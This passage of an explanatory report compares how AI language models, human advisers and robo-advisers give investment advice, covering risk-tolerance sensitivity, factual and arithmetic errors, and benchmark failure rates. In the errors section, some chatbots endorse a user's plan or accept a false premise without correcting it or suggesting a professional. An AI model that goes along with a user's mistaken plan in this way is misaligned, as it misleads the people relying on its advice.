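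Advice also has to be judged by the risk the client bears over the twenty years, not only by the final sum. With the first set of inputs used earlier, the textbook formula gave a best equity share of 41 per cent. The human average and the cautious model are both within 8 percentage points of that, and either error would cost the client less than 0.05 percentage points a year. For the bolder investor, whose best share was 77 per cent, the human average would cost about 0.25 points a year and the cautious model about 0.55. In both cases a 1 per cent fee matters more than the choice between the two portfolios.

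The comparison leaves out any other help that the adviser's fee pays for. It also assumes that chatbot users buy what the model recommends, when they may buy something else or nothing.

### Disagreement about the same client

The human average hides a lot of disagreement among advisers. Some of the spread of 1.58 portfolios is legitimate, because a 25-year-old and a 74-year-old should usually get different advice. But age, the recorded fact most closely tied to the human recommendations, accounts for only about 17 per cent of their variation. The correlations in the draft imply that age, sex, wealth, income, spending and the amount to invest together account for about 19 per cent.

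Most of the remaining variation must come from advisers disagreeing about the same client. If all of it did, the spread among advisers judging one client would be about 1.4 portfolios, or roughly 16 percentage points of the client's money in shares. Two advisers chosen at random would then differ by about 18 points on average. These estimates are rough and probably somewhat high, because the client descriptions also contained details that the researchers did not record as numbers, such as Adam's certainty about what he wants to invest in.

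As the earlier example showed, an error of about this size costs little in the textbook model. But a client whose adviser is much further off can lose a good deal more, and she has no way of knowing that another adviser in the same office would have given her different advice.

The scatter in human advice also affects how to interpret the models' narrower spread. If about a fifth of the human variation follows the clients, the part that reflects differences between clients has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 portfolios. Even the most uniform model in the draft had a total spread of 1.02, and much of that probably reflects real distinctions between clients, because a model asked the same thing repeatedly tends to give similar answers. King's College London reports that most models in the published study were less responsive than the advisers to clients' circumstances. That may be right,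 but a smaller spread alone does not establish it, because a person who guessed at random would have a very large spread.

The closest AI equivalent to disagreement among the 190 advisers is disagreement among models. In the draft, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite, given only the client's description, differed by almost one whole portfolio on average. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, put one portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, each in its own language, and found that the advice varied by model but barely by country. A saver's choice of chatbot therefore affects how much risk they are advised to take, probably without their intending it.

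### How strongly each reacts to the client's own answer

Rumpf and the same co-authors compared professionals and lay people with a language model in *From Humans to Algorithms*, a 2026 sequel to their experiment. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model's advice responded about three times as strongly as human advice to the client's declared risk tolerance. If a human adviser would put 5 percentage points more of a portfolio into shares for a client who declared a risk tolerance one step higher, the model would put in about 15 more.

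A strong response to a client's stated willingness to take risk isn't necessarily a mistake. That willingness is for her to decide, and Bakshi and colleagues point out that human advisers often tailor portfolios only weakly. Responding strongly becomes a problem when her answer is a poor measurement. In an American household survey that asked the same people the same question in 2007 and 2009, with four possible answers, 41 per cent chose a different answer the second time.

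Bakshi and colleagues tested how this affects advice. They described 800 of these households to seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each household appeared once with its 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer, with all other facts unchanged. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. When they sent an identical prompt twice, it moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

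The financial crisis happened between the two interviews, so some people probably changed their minds for good reason. But the researchers found similar changes among 171 people from Basel and Berlin who rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

The model's inconsistency therefore has a different source from the private bankers'. A client who describes herself the same way to one model several times will get steady advice, but may get very different advice if she ticks the neighbouring box. Several human advisers will give her different advice even if she tells them all the same thing. The model would pose a greater risk to the 60-year-old who calls herself adventurous if her answer reflects a good week in the markets.

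Asking the client about an inconsistent answer could help. Bakshi and colleagues scripted conversations for 200 of the households in which the client's answer differed by one step from an earlier one. When the models advised at once, that step moved the stock share by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser first asked a follow-up question and the client said she had picked the wrong statement, the stock share was only 1.9 points from what it would have been without the slip. If she said she meant the new answer, the models still adjusted fully to it. This is close to a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and the replies were clear, while real clients may not know which answer they meant.

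Simply warning the models that such answers are unreliable worked less well. After the warning, clients who had said they would take no financial risk at all got an average of 22 per cent in stocks, up from 4 per cent, which went against the wishes of any who meant what they said.

### What the experiments leave out

These comparisons have to be simple enough for hundreds of people and several models to complete, which makes them fair but removes much of what an adviser does. Neither the bankers nor the models could ask Adam why he spends nearly twice his salary, though with retirement five years away that may matter more than whether he holds portfolio 3 or 4. The models in the draft also had to reply with a single choice and no commentary. Most of the clients in these experiments were invented, including all of those in Baeckström and Matkovskyy's study, who were far richer than the people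 most likely to turn to a free chatbot.

The advisers also gave their answers years before the models came out, just before the pandemic and the rise in interest rates that followed it. If the advisers would now recommend more bonds because bonds pay more, the models would look less cautious by comparison.

Models also change faster than research about them. Thorsten Hens and Trine Nordlie compared how professional bankers, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard assessed the risk profiles of ten client cases. Google had renamed Bard as Gemini by the time the University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025) summarised their work, and the comparison is now dated.

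Nobody knows the right portfolio for Adam or the other nine clients, and this is the most serious gap. Calling the models too cautious assumes that the average banker is right, and there is some reason to doubt that. The bankers reported that their real clients held about 28 per cent of their portfolios in shares and 32 per cent in cash, whereas their average recommendation for the invented clients implies about 49 per cent in shares. Real clients may keep cash for reasons that the descriptions didn't include, or may refuse advice to take more risk. Still, the most cautious model configuration in the draft recommended 36 per cent in shares, which was closer to the real clients' holdings than the bankers' average recommendation was.

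Fraud is one of the few areas where a researcher can mark advice as wrong whatever the client's circumstances. Powdthavee (2026) gave twelve investment scenarios, some of them fraudulent, to seven leading language models and to 1,201 members of the public acting as advisers. The people endorsed the fraudulent investments 13 to 14 per cent of the time, and the models never did. When the investor was keen to go ahead, the people were two to four times as likely as the models to withhold a warning. The result is weak evidence of how licensed advisers would perform, but a fair measure of how the friends and relatives many people consult instead would.

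## What decides the recommendation

Researchers can work out which facts an adviser's recommendations depend on by studying thousands of clients at once. They have done this for human advisers, language models and robo-advisers, and the results differed for each.

### In Canada, the adviser counted for more than the client

In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) used Canadian records similar to those used in research on advisers' own investments. Their main sample covered 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients at three firms between 1999 and 2012. When a client signed up, the adviser recorded the client's risk tolerance, time horizon, income, net worth and financial knowledge on a form. The researchers used the forms, along with each client's age, sex and occupation, to predict how much of the client's portfolio was in shares.

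The researchers measured how much of the variation between portfolios their predictions explained, from zero for useless predictions to 100 per cent for perfect ones. All the client characteristics together explained 13 per cent. When the researchers also took account of which adviser each client had, the figure rose to 32 per cent. In the version that Foerster and colleagues published in 2017, the figures are 12 and 30 per cent, and the adviser's identity alone explains 22 per cent, more than all the client characteristics together.

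Advisers differed widely even when their clients looked alike on paper. Clients of an adviser bolder than three-quarters of advisers held 20 percentage points more of their portfolios in shares than clients of an adviser more cautious than three-quarters. For someone with £60,000, that is £12,000 more in shares.

Advisers adjusted portfolios to clients' risk tolerance, but much less to their age. The least risk-tolerant clients held about 40 per cent in shares on average and the most tolerant about 80 per cent. Clients under 40 held up to 75 per cent in shares, and those approaching retirement only 5 to 10 points less. Fidelity's Canadian target-date funds, which change their mix automatically as the saver ages, start at 85 per cent and fall to about 40 per cent at 65. Nobody has shown that Fidelity's schedule is right, but clients near retirement held much more in shares than it sets, which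 would hurt the 60-year-old with three years left to work if share prices fell.

The link between the adviser's identity and the recommendation is hard to explain just by cautious people choosing cautious advisers. Foerster and colleagues tested this explanation on clients who had to change adviser because the old one had died, retired or left the business. They counted only new purchases, since a client may keep old funds for years. They also estimated a personal average for each client, which captures everything about the client that stays the same, whether or not it appears on a form. These averages accounted for 31 per cent of the variation, and adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 48 per cent. The test used only a small part of the data, about 470 advisers.

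Foerster and colleagues found that an adviser's own portfolio predicted how risky the clients' portfolios were better than any other adviser characteristic they measured. For every 10 percentage points more that an adviser personally held in shares, the clients held about 2.5 points more. Advisers over 60 also put about 10 points more of their clients' money in shares than the youngest advisers did, and their own holdings did not explain the difference. Foerster and colleagues suggest that older advisers may worry less about their reputations, or may respond more to the higher commission on share funds. Together, the adviser's portfolio, age and sex accounted for only 15 per cent of the differences between advisers.

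### Reconstructing a language model's rule

Ross and Lo had an easier task because they could test the same adviser with as many clients as they liked. They gave each of four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4) 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. The models had to divide each client's money among the products and explain their choices.

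To work out what rule each language model was following, Ross and Lo then built a stand-in, a simple statistical model that predicts the language model's allocation from the client's profile. For each type of investment, they tried a weighted sum of the client's traits and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They kept whichever predicted better for clients not used to fit it. A stand-in is a fair guide to what the language model responds to only if it predicts well. The stand-in accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the share of money that GPT-4o put into equities.

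Ross and Lo then measured how much the stand-in's predictions relied on each trait. They scaled these importance scores to add up to 1 and summed their squares:

$$\text{concentration} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_k^2,$$

where $s_1$ is the importance of the first trait, $s_2$ that of the second, and so on. If ten traits matter equally, the index is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$. If only one matters, it is 1. For GPT-4o's equity allocation it was 0.78. Stated risk tolerance had an importance of 0.882, and the square of that alone is 0.778, so everything else in the profile added almost nothing.

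The table shows the weight of risk tolerance in the decisions about shares and bonds, first without web search and then with it.

| Model | Shares | Shares, with search | Bonds | Bonds, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |

Ross and Lo put the weight at 57 to 88 per cent for most models. Without search, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the newer models, fall within that range. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini the weight is 39 to 55 per cent, still more than for any other trait. GPT-5.4 also made some decisions more sensibly. It based how much cash a client should hold mainly on the client's liquid assets, whereas GPT-4o based it on risk tolerance.

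Web search helped unevenly. It halved the weight GPT-4o gave to risk tolerance in decisions about cash, but increased the weight GPT-5.4 Mini gave it in decisions about shares and bonds. All four models spread clients' money more widely when they searched. However, the GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios, perhaps because their searches returned the same current products.

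Search improved GPT-5.4's explanations more than its decisions. Two models from other companies rated its explanation more thorough with search in 83 per cent of cases, but the weight of risk tolerance in its share allocations fell only from 55 to 51 per cent. A supervisor judging by the explanations would have overestimated how much the decisions had improved.

A high concentration score can reflect a sensible rule. GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts scored 0.70 because 84 per cent of the weight fell on whether the client was saving for education. That narrow rule was a good one because the menu included a college savings plan, which is of little use to other clients. The index measures only how narrow a rule is, so someone still has to judge whether the rule depends on the right factor.

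Variety in a model's portfolios doesn't show that it is using the whole client profile. Of the four models, GPT-4o relied most heavily on a single answer, yet its portfolios differed most from client to client. A firm that checked only how much portfolios differed between clients would have ranked GPT-4o first.

### Whether risk tolerance should dominate

Some researchers think the models are broadly right. According to Ross and Lo, *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance and treated it as appropriate under modern portfolio theory. The textbook formula in the first section supports this view. Risk aversion is its only term that varies between clients, since the expected return and variance of shares are the same for everyone. By that formula, an adviser who changes the recommendation because of a client's age or job is making a mistake.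 Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023), in *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, also judged GPT-4's portfolios suitable, although the portfolios responded little to the client's time horizon.

But the formula applies to all of a person's wealth, and for most working people the largest part of that is future pay. Suppose two savers each have £60,000 and the same risk aversion, for which the formula gives 41 per cent in shares. One is 30, with a secure job and future pay worth £540,000 today. She has £600,000 in all, and the formula puts £246,000 of it in shares. Because her secure salary is much like a bond, the shares have to come from her savings, and since she has saved less than £246,000, all her savings should go into shares. The other saver has retired and has nothing else to live on, so the formula puts only £24,600 in shares.

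An adviser who went by risk tolerance alone would give both of them 41 per cent. Under the theory, the recommendation depends on the client's circumstances as well as their attitude to risk. Foerster and colleagues point out that, in most of the richer models of portfolio choice, older people and those with risky earnings should also hold fewer shares.

Ross and Lo object on legal grounds. Suitability also covers a client's capacity for risk, and a model that relies mainly on her own description takes little account of it. Their own figures support this objection more strongly for GPT-4o than for GPT-5.4.

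### How far one answer should move the advice

Even if attitude to risk should matter most, a ticked box measures it imperfectly. In the experiment by Bakshi and colleagues described earlier, seven models changed their recommended share in stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points when a household's 2007 risk answer was replaced with a different one from 2009. Some of that change is justified, because the answer does give information about the client. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much of it is justified using classical test theory, which psychologists developed to deal with unreliable test scores.

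The theory treats each answer as the client's true attitude plus random noise. The correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers was 0.47, so about 47 per cent of the variation in answers reflects real differences in attitude and the other 53 per cent is noise. Facts such as age, income and wealth predict 21 per cent of the variation. An adviser who knows those facts already has that part, which leaves 79 per cent, of which 26 is real:

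$$\frac{0.47-0.21}{1-0.21} \approx 0.33.$$

If a client's answer is one level higher than her circumstances would predict, the adviser should therefore raise the estimate of her attitude by only a third of a level. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its recommendation by about 27 points for each level of the answer. If it had counted only a third of each level, the change would have been about 9 points.

This assumes that the models were not already applying a discount. To check, the researchers told them that answers to the question were very reliable. A model that had been discounting those answers should then have responded to them more strongly. Five of the seven models barely changed their responses. Claude Haiku 5.5's ordinary response was 89 per cent as strong as its response with the note, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77 per cent as strong. For a model applying the full discount, the figure would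 have been 33 per cent. The check is indirect, because a model could ignore the note or overreact to it.

The theory also treats every change between the two interviews as noise. If the financial crisis made some people more cautious, the answers are more reliable than 0.47 suggests and the models should follow them more closely. The table applies the formula to GPT-6.1 Sol's 27 points, assuming higher reliability.

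| Reliability of the answer | Discount factor | Justified change per level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47, the American survey | 0.33 | 9 points |
| 0.57, the Swiss and German retest after six months | 0.46 | 12 points |
| 0.68, the average for stated-risk measures in that retest | 0.59 | 16 points |
| 0.80, higher than any single question the researchers know of | 0.75 | 20 points |

The models overreact at every level in the table, by a factor that falls from three to about 1.3. At 0.80, the swing in Claude Sonnet 5.5's advice was statistically indistinguishable from the justified swing. Bakshi and colleagues do not claim to know the right portfolio for any household, so they present the discount as a test of whether a model is consistent with its own view of risk.

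Neither telling the models that they had a legal duty to act in the client's best interest nor having clients describe themselves in their own words changed the average swing by more than a few points. In another test, the researchers described 100 households eleven times each, changing only the risk rating, which ran from 0 to 10. The recommended share in stocks was 48 to 72 points higher at 10 than at 0, depending on the model. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any household, whatever its age or wealth.

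The models did take account of age. Among clients who rated themselves 10, they recommended an average of 85 per cent in shares for those under 40 and 55 per cent for those aged 60 or over. If the 60-year-old who calls herself adventurous got 55 per cent, a 40 per cent fall in shares would cost her £13,200. The remaining £46,800 would cover her £5,000 a year for just over nine years, compared with less than eight if she had 90 per cent in shares. But the profiles did not include planned retirement dates, so a 60-year-old who meant to work until 75 would have got the same advice.

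Unreliable answers affect young people most because the models limit older clients' exposure. The average swing was 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Poorer households also had larger swings than richer ones, but mainly because they were younger.

### Comparing the human and AI figures

The 13 per cent for Canadian clients and the 88 per cent for GPT-4o measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the model pays far more attention to its clients. The Canadian figure describes what people held, and a client may refuse advice or keep an old fund to avoid an exit charge. Ross and Lo's figure describes recommendations, which nobody had to accept.

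The clients also differed. More than half of the Canadians gave the same answer, "moderate", to the risk question, so their answers could not explain much of the variation in their portfolios. Ross and Lo spread their invented clients evenly over four levels of tolerance. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Compared with clients of very low tolerance, Canadians with low-to-moderate, moderate and high tolerance held about 17, 31 and 40 points more in shares. If those four groups were equally common, the differences between them would have a standard deviation of about 15 points. The range of the Canadian portfolios suggests that clients with the same characteristics differed by a standard deviation of about 20 points. Risk tolerance alone would then account for

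$$\frac{15^2}{15^2+20^2} = 36\%$$

of the variation, nearly three times what all the client characteristics accounted for in the real data.

The remaining gap comes mostly from large differences between human advisers that have nothing to do with the client. In every comparison, the models also responded more strongly to the client's stated risk tolerance. Canadian portfolios differed by about 40 points between the least and most risk-tolerant clients, compared with 48 to 72 points for the models. Bakshi and colleagues found a larger difference, with the models responding 1.9 to 2.7 times as strongly as American households' actual holdings. Rumpf and colleagues compared recommendations directly and found a ratio of about three.

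A model may still lean toward a particular level of risk, much as an adviser's personal portfolio does. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, asked three older models to answer Charles Schwab's investor questionnaire as if they were individual investors, 100 times each. GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive, Gemini 1.5 Pro as moderate, and Llama 3.1 as slightly more cautious than Gemini. Their average risk scores ranged from 19.7 to 24.7.

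These differences were small compared with the effect of briefly describing the investor. Scores fell to between 9 and 11 when the prompt described the investor as risk-averse, and rose to between 34 and 39 when it described the investor as risk-seeking. Cho and colleagues did not ask the models for advice, but their results suggest that a model's own leaning would matter most to someone who types only "How should I invest £60,000?"

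### The same client at different robo-advisers

A robo-adviser follows a fixed rule, which researchers can recover by submitting every combination of answers to its questions. Scherer and Lehner (2022) did this for 16 German robo-advisers that together held about 78 per cent of the market's assets, and collected some 243,000 recommendations. They found little tailoring, with twelve of the firms offering ten or fewer portfolios. The firms' questions were more alike than their portfolios. For example, five firms recommended holding only shares for some sets of answers, while the others never did.

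At most of the firms, three questions accounted for nearly everything that could be explained about the recommendation. An earlier study by Michael Tertilt and Peter Scholz, which the CFA Institute summarised, examined 13 robo-advisers in Germany, Britain and the United States in 2016 and also found that many of the questions had no effect on the recommendation. Heavy reliance on a few answers is therefore not unique to language models, since firms were building it into much simpler software years earlier.

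The firms gave the most weight to different answers. At twelve of the German firms, the most influential question was about attitude to risk. At three it was about investment experience, which has little place in portfolio theory. Scherer and Lehner attribute this to regulation, since European guidance tells firms to watch for clients who combine little knowledge with an aggressive attitude. At another firm, the client's investment goal accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in recommendations.

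One of the largest US robo-advisers weighed investors' answers in yet another way. In *What drives robo advice*, Scherer and Lehner tested it with 151,200 types of investor and found that the type of goal and the time horizon most influenced how much it recommended investing in shares.

Suppose the 60-year-old has never invested before. A firm that bases its recommendation on attitude to risk would put her near the top of its range because she calls herself adventurous. A firm that bases it on experience would put her near the bottom. That is closer to what she needs, but the reason has nothing to do with her retirement. The American firm would probably give most weight to the three years she has left before retirement. She could fill in all three forms truthfully and have no way to tell which answers had determined the recommendations.

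None of the German firms asked enough questions to estimate the value of a client's future pay or the rest of the household's finances. Scherer and Lehner think this is a commercial choice. A young civil servant who dislikes risk might sensibly hold only shares, because her salary already works like a large holding of bonds. But she might not trust a firm that recommended this, and if shares then fell and she sued, the firm would have to defend the advice despite her statement that she disliked risk.

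## Mistakes of fact, rule and arithmetic

An adviser can weigh a client's circumstances sensibly and still cost her money by misquoting a tax limit or getting a sum wrong. These errors are easier to study than a choice of portfolio, because a researcher can often look up or calculate the right answer. They include stating wrong or outdated rules, miscalculating, failing to ask for necessary facts, accepting false premises, and failing to tell the client that she needs a professional.

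### How each kind of error costs money

The largest potential loss in recent tests came from a wrong rule about pension tax. Saturn, a British technology firm, put personal finance questions to popular chatbots in 2026. According to Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the pension error, which could have left a saver with a £17,500 charge from HMRC, the UK tax authority. Claude also invented a rule that let graduates stop repaying their student loans if they moved abroad.

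Outdated rules are harder to spot because they used to be right. In a 2026 test by the British consumer organisation Which?, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) quoted rates of capital gains tax that had not applied since October 2024. A higher-rate taxpayer with a taxable gain of £20,000 on shares would expect to pay £4,000 at the old rate of 20 per cent, but would owe £4,800 at the current rate of 24 per cent.

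Some errors come from doing correct arithmetic on the wrong starting figure. Schlosky and Raskie (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Financial Advisor*, described a man who owes $500,000 from sports betting and then wins $750,000 in a lottery. ChatGPT-4o suggested paying off the debt, keeping $50,000 for emergencies and investing $150,000. This plan works only if the prize is untaxed. American lotteries withhold 24 per cent of a large prize for federal tax, which is $180,000 here, so he would have $70,000 left after paying the debt, not the $200,000 the plan requires. ChatGPT-4o did mention tax when the researchers first told it to act as a highly competent adviser, and they found ChatGPT-5 more accurate with numbers.

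AI models also miscalculate. Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska (2025), who work for the online calculator company Omni Calculator, gave 500 everyday problems in finance, physics, health and other fields to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models got between 45 and 63 per cent right. About a third of the errors were mistakes in calculation, and another third were mainly rounding, which would rarely matter to a saver.

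An adviser can also do the arithmetic correctly but give the wrong answer because they haven't checked the client's circumstances. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the financial technology firm TIFIN, gives the example of an investor in India's mutual funds who asks how much she will receive if she sells. She put 500,000 rupees into a bond fund, and her holding is now worth 552,835. If she lives in India, she receives the full amount and settles the tax later, but if she lives abroad, 31.2 per cent of her gain is deducted as tax first and she receives about 536,350. An adviser who doesn't check where she lives may therefore overstate the payment by 16,484 rupees.

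Yadav and colleagues found that weaker AI agents assumed a default investor, and in one run the agent never opened the profile that recorded the investor's residence. The researchers chose these agents, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1, because the agents had failed in earlier trials, so the experiment can show how the error arises but not how common it is. The newest models looked up the investor's residence without prompting. When Which? asked five chatbots how much it could borrow for a mortgage, all of them asked about salary, but only ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity also asked about the deposit.

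AI tools sometimes fail to correct a false premise in the user's question. In September 2025 Which? asked six of them, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a British tax-free savings account, and the allowance was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. A saver who followed the bad advice would have broken HMRC's rules, but at little cost. If the extra £5,000 earned 5 per cent, a basic-rate taxpayer would owe at most £50 a year in tax on the interest.

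Far more can be at stake when an adviser doesn't tell a client to see a professional. Schlosky and Raskie described a couple who find $500,000 in cash and jewellery in the walls of their new home and put most of the cash into index funds. ChatGPT-4o endorsed their decisions and assumed the money was theirs, although the law on this is complicated. The couple needed to see a lawyer before investing, because if a previous owner had a valid claim, the couple could owe the whole sum, including anything they had lost in the market. Laughlin writes that the Which? testers were surprised by how rarely the tools recommended a registered professional on legal and financial questions.

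### What the Saturn test measured

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) is the source of the widely reported figure that chatbots get financial questions wrong 57 per cent of the time. The firm asked 18 models 121 questions about British personal finance, including pensions, debt, mortgages and inheritance tax. It put each question to each model five times, for a total of 10,890 answers. The 57 per cent figure excludes one model that its developer had since retired.

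| Model | Answers that failed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), the best | 39% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna | 58% |
| Grok 4.5 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst | 82% |
| Average of 17 models | 57% |

Free models failed 63 per cent of the time and paid models 49 per cent, so people who can least afford advice are likely to get the worst answers. The average failure rate was 88 per cent on hard questions, which combined several tax rules and needed precise figures. Even Claude Opus 5 failed 67 per cent of them.

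The scoring explains much of this. According to Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, an answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Suppose a model gets each required item right with probability $p$, independently of the others. An answer that needs $k$ items then passes with probability

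$$p^k.$$

If errors were independent, a model that gets 90 per cent of the items right would pass 43 per cent of questions with eight required items and 12 per cent of questions with twenty. Those happen to be Saturn's average pass rates for all questions and for hard ones. Real errors are not independent, and Saturn's questions may have needed fewer items, but a model can have a low pass rate under this rule even when its answers are mostly right.

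The breakdown of errors is consistent with this. Of the failures, 37.1 per cent were incomplete answers that fitted no other category, 18.4 per cent were missing figures, limits or deadlines, 6.1 per cent were invented rules and 2.3 per cent were outdated guidance. If each failed answer had one main fault, about 32 per cent of all answers failed because they left something out, about 5 per cent because they gave an invented or outdated rule, and another 20 per cent for other reasons, such as miscalculation.

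Omissions can still be harmful. Some models told people in debt to pay off the highest-interest debts first, without putting rent and council tax ahead of them. That advice is sensible for someone who owes money only on credit cards, but a tenant who follows it could fall behind on rent and be evicted.

Saturn also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI software to more than 750 advice firms, and Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) reports that it planned to launch a new system for them in September, the month it published the test. It would gain if savers left free chatbots for advisers who use its products, or if regulators restricted the chatbots, as its chief executive has urged. This doesn't make the figures false, but Saturn chose the questions and decided what counted as a complete answer, and a more lenient marker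 could have produced a much lower failure rate from the same answers.

### Other tests, and newer models

Which? gave partial credit in its September 2025 test. Experts marked answers to 40 questions for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and combined the marks into a score out of 100. Meta AI scored 55, ChatGPT 64, Copilot 68, Gemini 69, AI Overviews 70 and Perplexity 71. Money was one of four subjects, alongside law, health, and travel and consumer rights.

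The 2026 test asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions, all about money. Gemini came first with 68 per cent, and Perplexity, the previous winner, tied for last with ChatGPT on 60 per cent. Which? did not give the model versions, so nobody can tell whether Perplexity got worse or the questions got harder. Google objected that 15 queries were too few to be representative. OpenAI said its own trials with web search switched on gave different results.

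Language models do much better in professional exams. *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, a 2023 study of mock papers for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification, concluded that ChatGPT would probably fail the first two levels, while GPT-4 had a decent chance of passing with help in the prompt. By December 2025, *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* reported that most of the newer models it covered, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, passed all three levels. However, exam papers supply the facts needed to answer the questions, which people often leave out when they ask a chatbot for advice.

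Results also depend on the subject. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) includes a test of personal finance on which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the most consistently strong. On income tax planning, the six closed models, which only their developers can run, scored between 40 and 100 per cent, while the open models, which anyone can download, scored between 10 and 30 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second from bottom in Saturn's test, because the two tests asked different questions and marked them differently.

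Developers have since replaced most of the models Saturn tested. Qwen3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max, both released since the summer, answered 87 and 88 per cent of 238 hard financial reasoning questions correctly in AIMultiple's *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance*, compared with 63 per cent for an older Qwen3 model. Yadav and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered questions about the returns on Indian funds correctly every time the question included all the necessary details.

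They also tried questions that the data didn't fit well. In one, the user asked how much new money had flowed into a type of fund. A lookup tool returned the change in the fund's assets, vaguely labelled "growth", and GPT-4.1 reported this as the inflow, although it was 2.9 times the true figure. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 of 126 such answers, and mostly pointed out the mismatch or asked a question instead. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also a current model, and three small open models were each wrong between 99 and 113 times. The wrong figure was in the data, so a supervisor who checked the answer against its source would have passed it.

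### How often human advisers get it wrong

No human advisers took Saturn's test, so the nearest thing to a human baseline comes from regulators, who review advisers' files or study the advice given to real customers or people posing as customers. What they count as failure varies a good deal.

Britain's FSA sent mystery shoppers on 231 visits to banks and building societies for a review it published in 2013. It judged the advice unsuitable in 11 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent, the adviser had not gathered enough information to ensure the advice was suitable, which corresponds to the missing-fact error in AI advisers. Four years later its successor, the FCA, reviewed 1,142 pieces of advice from 656 firms and found about 4 per cent unsuitable. About 42 per cent failed to meet the disclosure rules, which cover what a firm must tell clients about its charges and services.

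In its *Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) assessed 64 examples of advice given to real customers who were in or approaching retirement. It rated 39 per cent of the examples poor, 58 per cent adequate and 3 per cent good, but 86 per cent of the customers believed they had received good advice. In 2018 ASIC published a review of 200 files from the advice businesses of five of the country's largest financial institutions, which also sold their own products. In 75 per cent of the files, the adviser had not shown that they complied with the legal duty to act in the client's best interests.

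| Review | Sample | Standard | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSA, 2013 | 231 mystery shopping visits | Suitable advice | 11%, plus 15% with too little information |
| ASIC, 2012 | 64 examples of retirement advice | Assessors' rating of quality | 39% poor |
| FCA, 2017 | 1,142 pieces of advice | Suitable advice | 4% |
| FCA, 2017 | The same | Disclosure rules | 42% |
| ASIC, 2018 | 200 files at large institutions | Evidence of acting in the client's best interests | 75% |
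| ASIC, 2018 | The same | Client likely to be significantly worse off | 10% |

Some of these samples are small or unrepresentative. ASIC's 39 per cent comes from 64 cases, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. The 2018 review concentrated on advice to move into the institutions' own products, where a conflict of interest was most likely, so its 75 per cent can't be generalised to all Australian advisers. The British Steel transfers are even less representative.

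### Why the two sets of rates don't compare

Saturn's 57 per cent failure rate for chatbots is about fourteen times the FCA's 4 per cent for human advisers, but lower than ASIC's 75 per cent. These figures don't establish whether chatbots or people do worse, because much of the difference in both comparisons comes from the standard applied. Within the FCA's review, one set of files failed on disclosure ten times as often as on suitability. Saturn's rule that an answer must contain everything is closer to a disclosure check, since an answer can fail it without recommending anything unsuitable.

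The tasks differ as well. Saturn's questions had definite answers that a marker could list in advance. A file review covers a whole recommendation to a client the adviser may have met several times, and a reviewer who disagrees with the judgement may still have to accept it as reasonable. An adviser who forgets a pension tax limit in a meeting can look it up that evening, and a colleague may check the letter before it goes out, so the file records only the corrected version. A chatbot's first reply is often all the user gets, although a model with web search can look things up too.

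An adviser can give good advice and still fail a file review for not recording the reasons. Chatbot tests have no equivalent error, because nobody expects a free chatbot to keep a file. File reviews can also miss errors, because the reviewer can't see what the adviser told the client in person. John, the steelworker whose adviser guaranteed that his pension would not lose money, remembered the promise, but a careful salesman would not have written it down.

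### A test that would be fair to both

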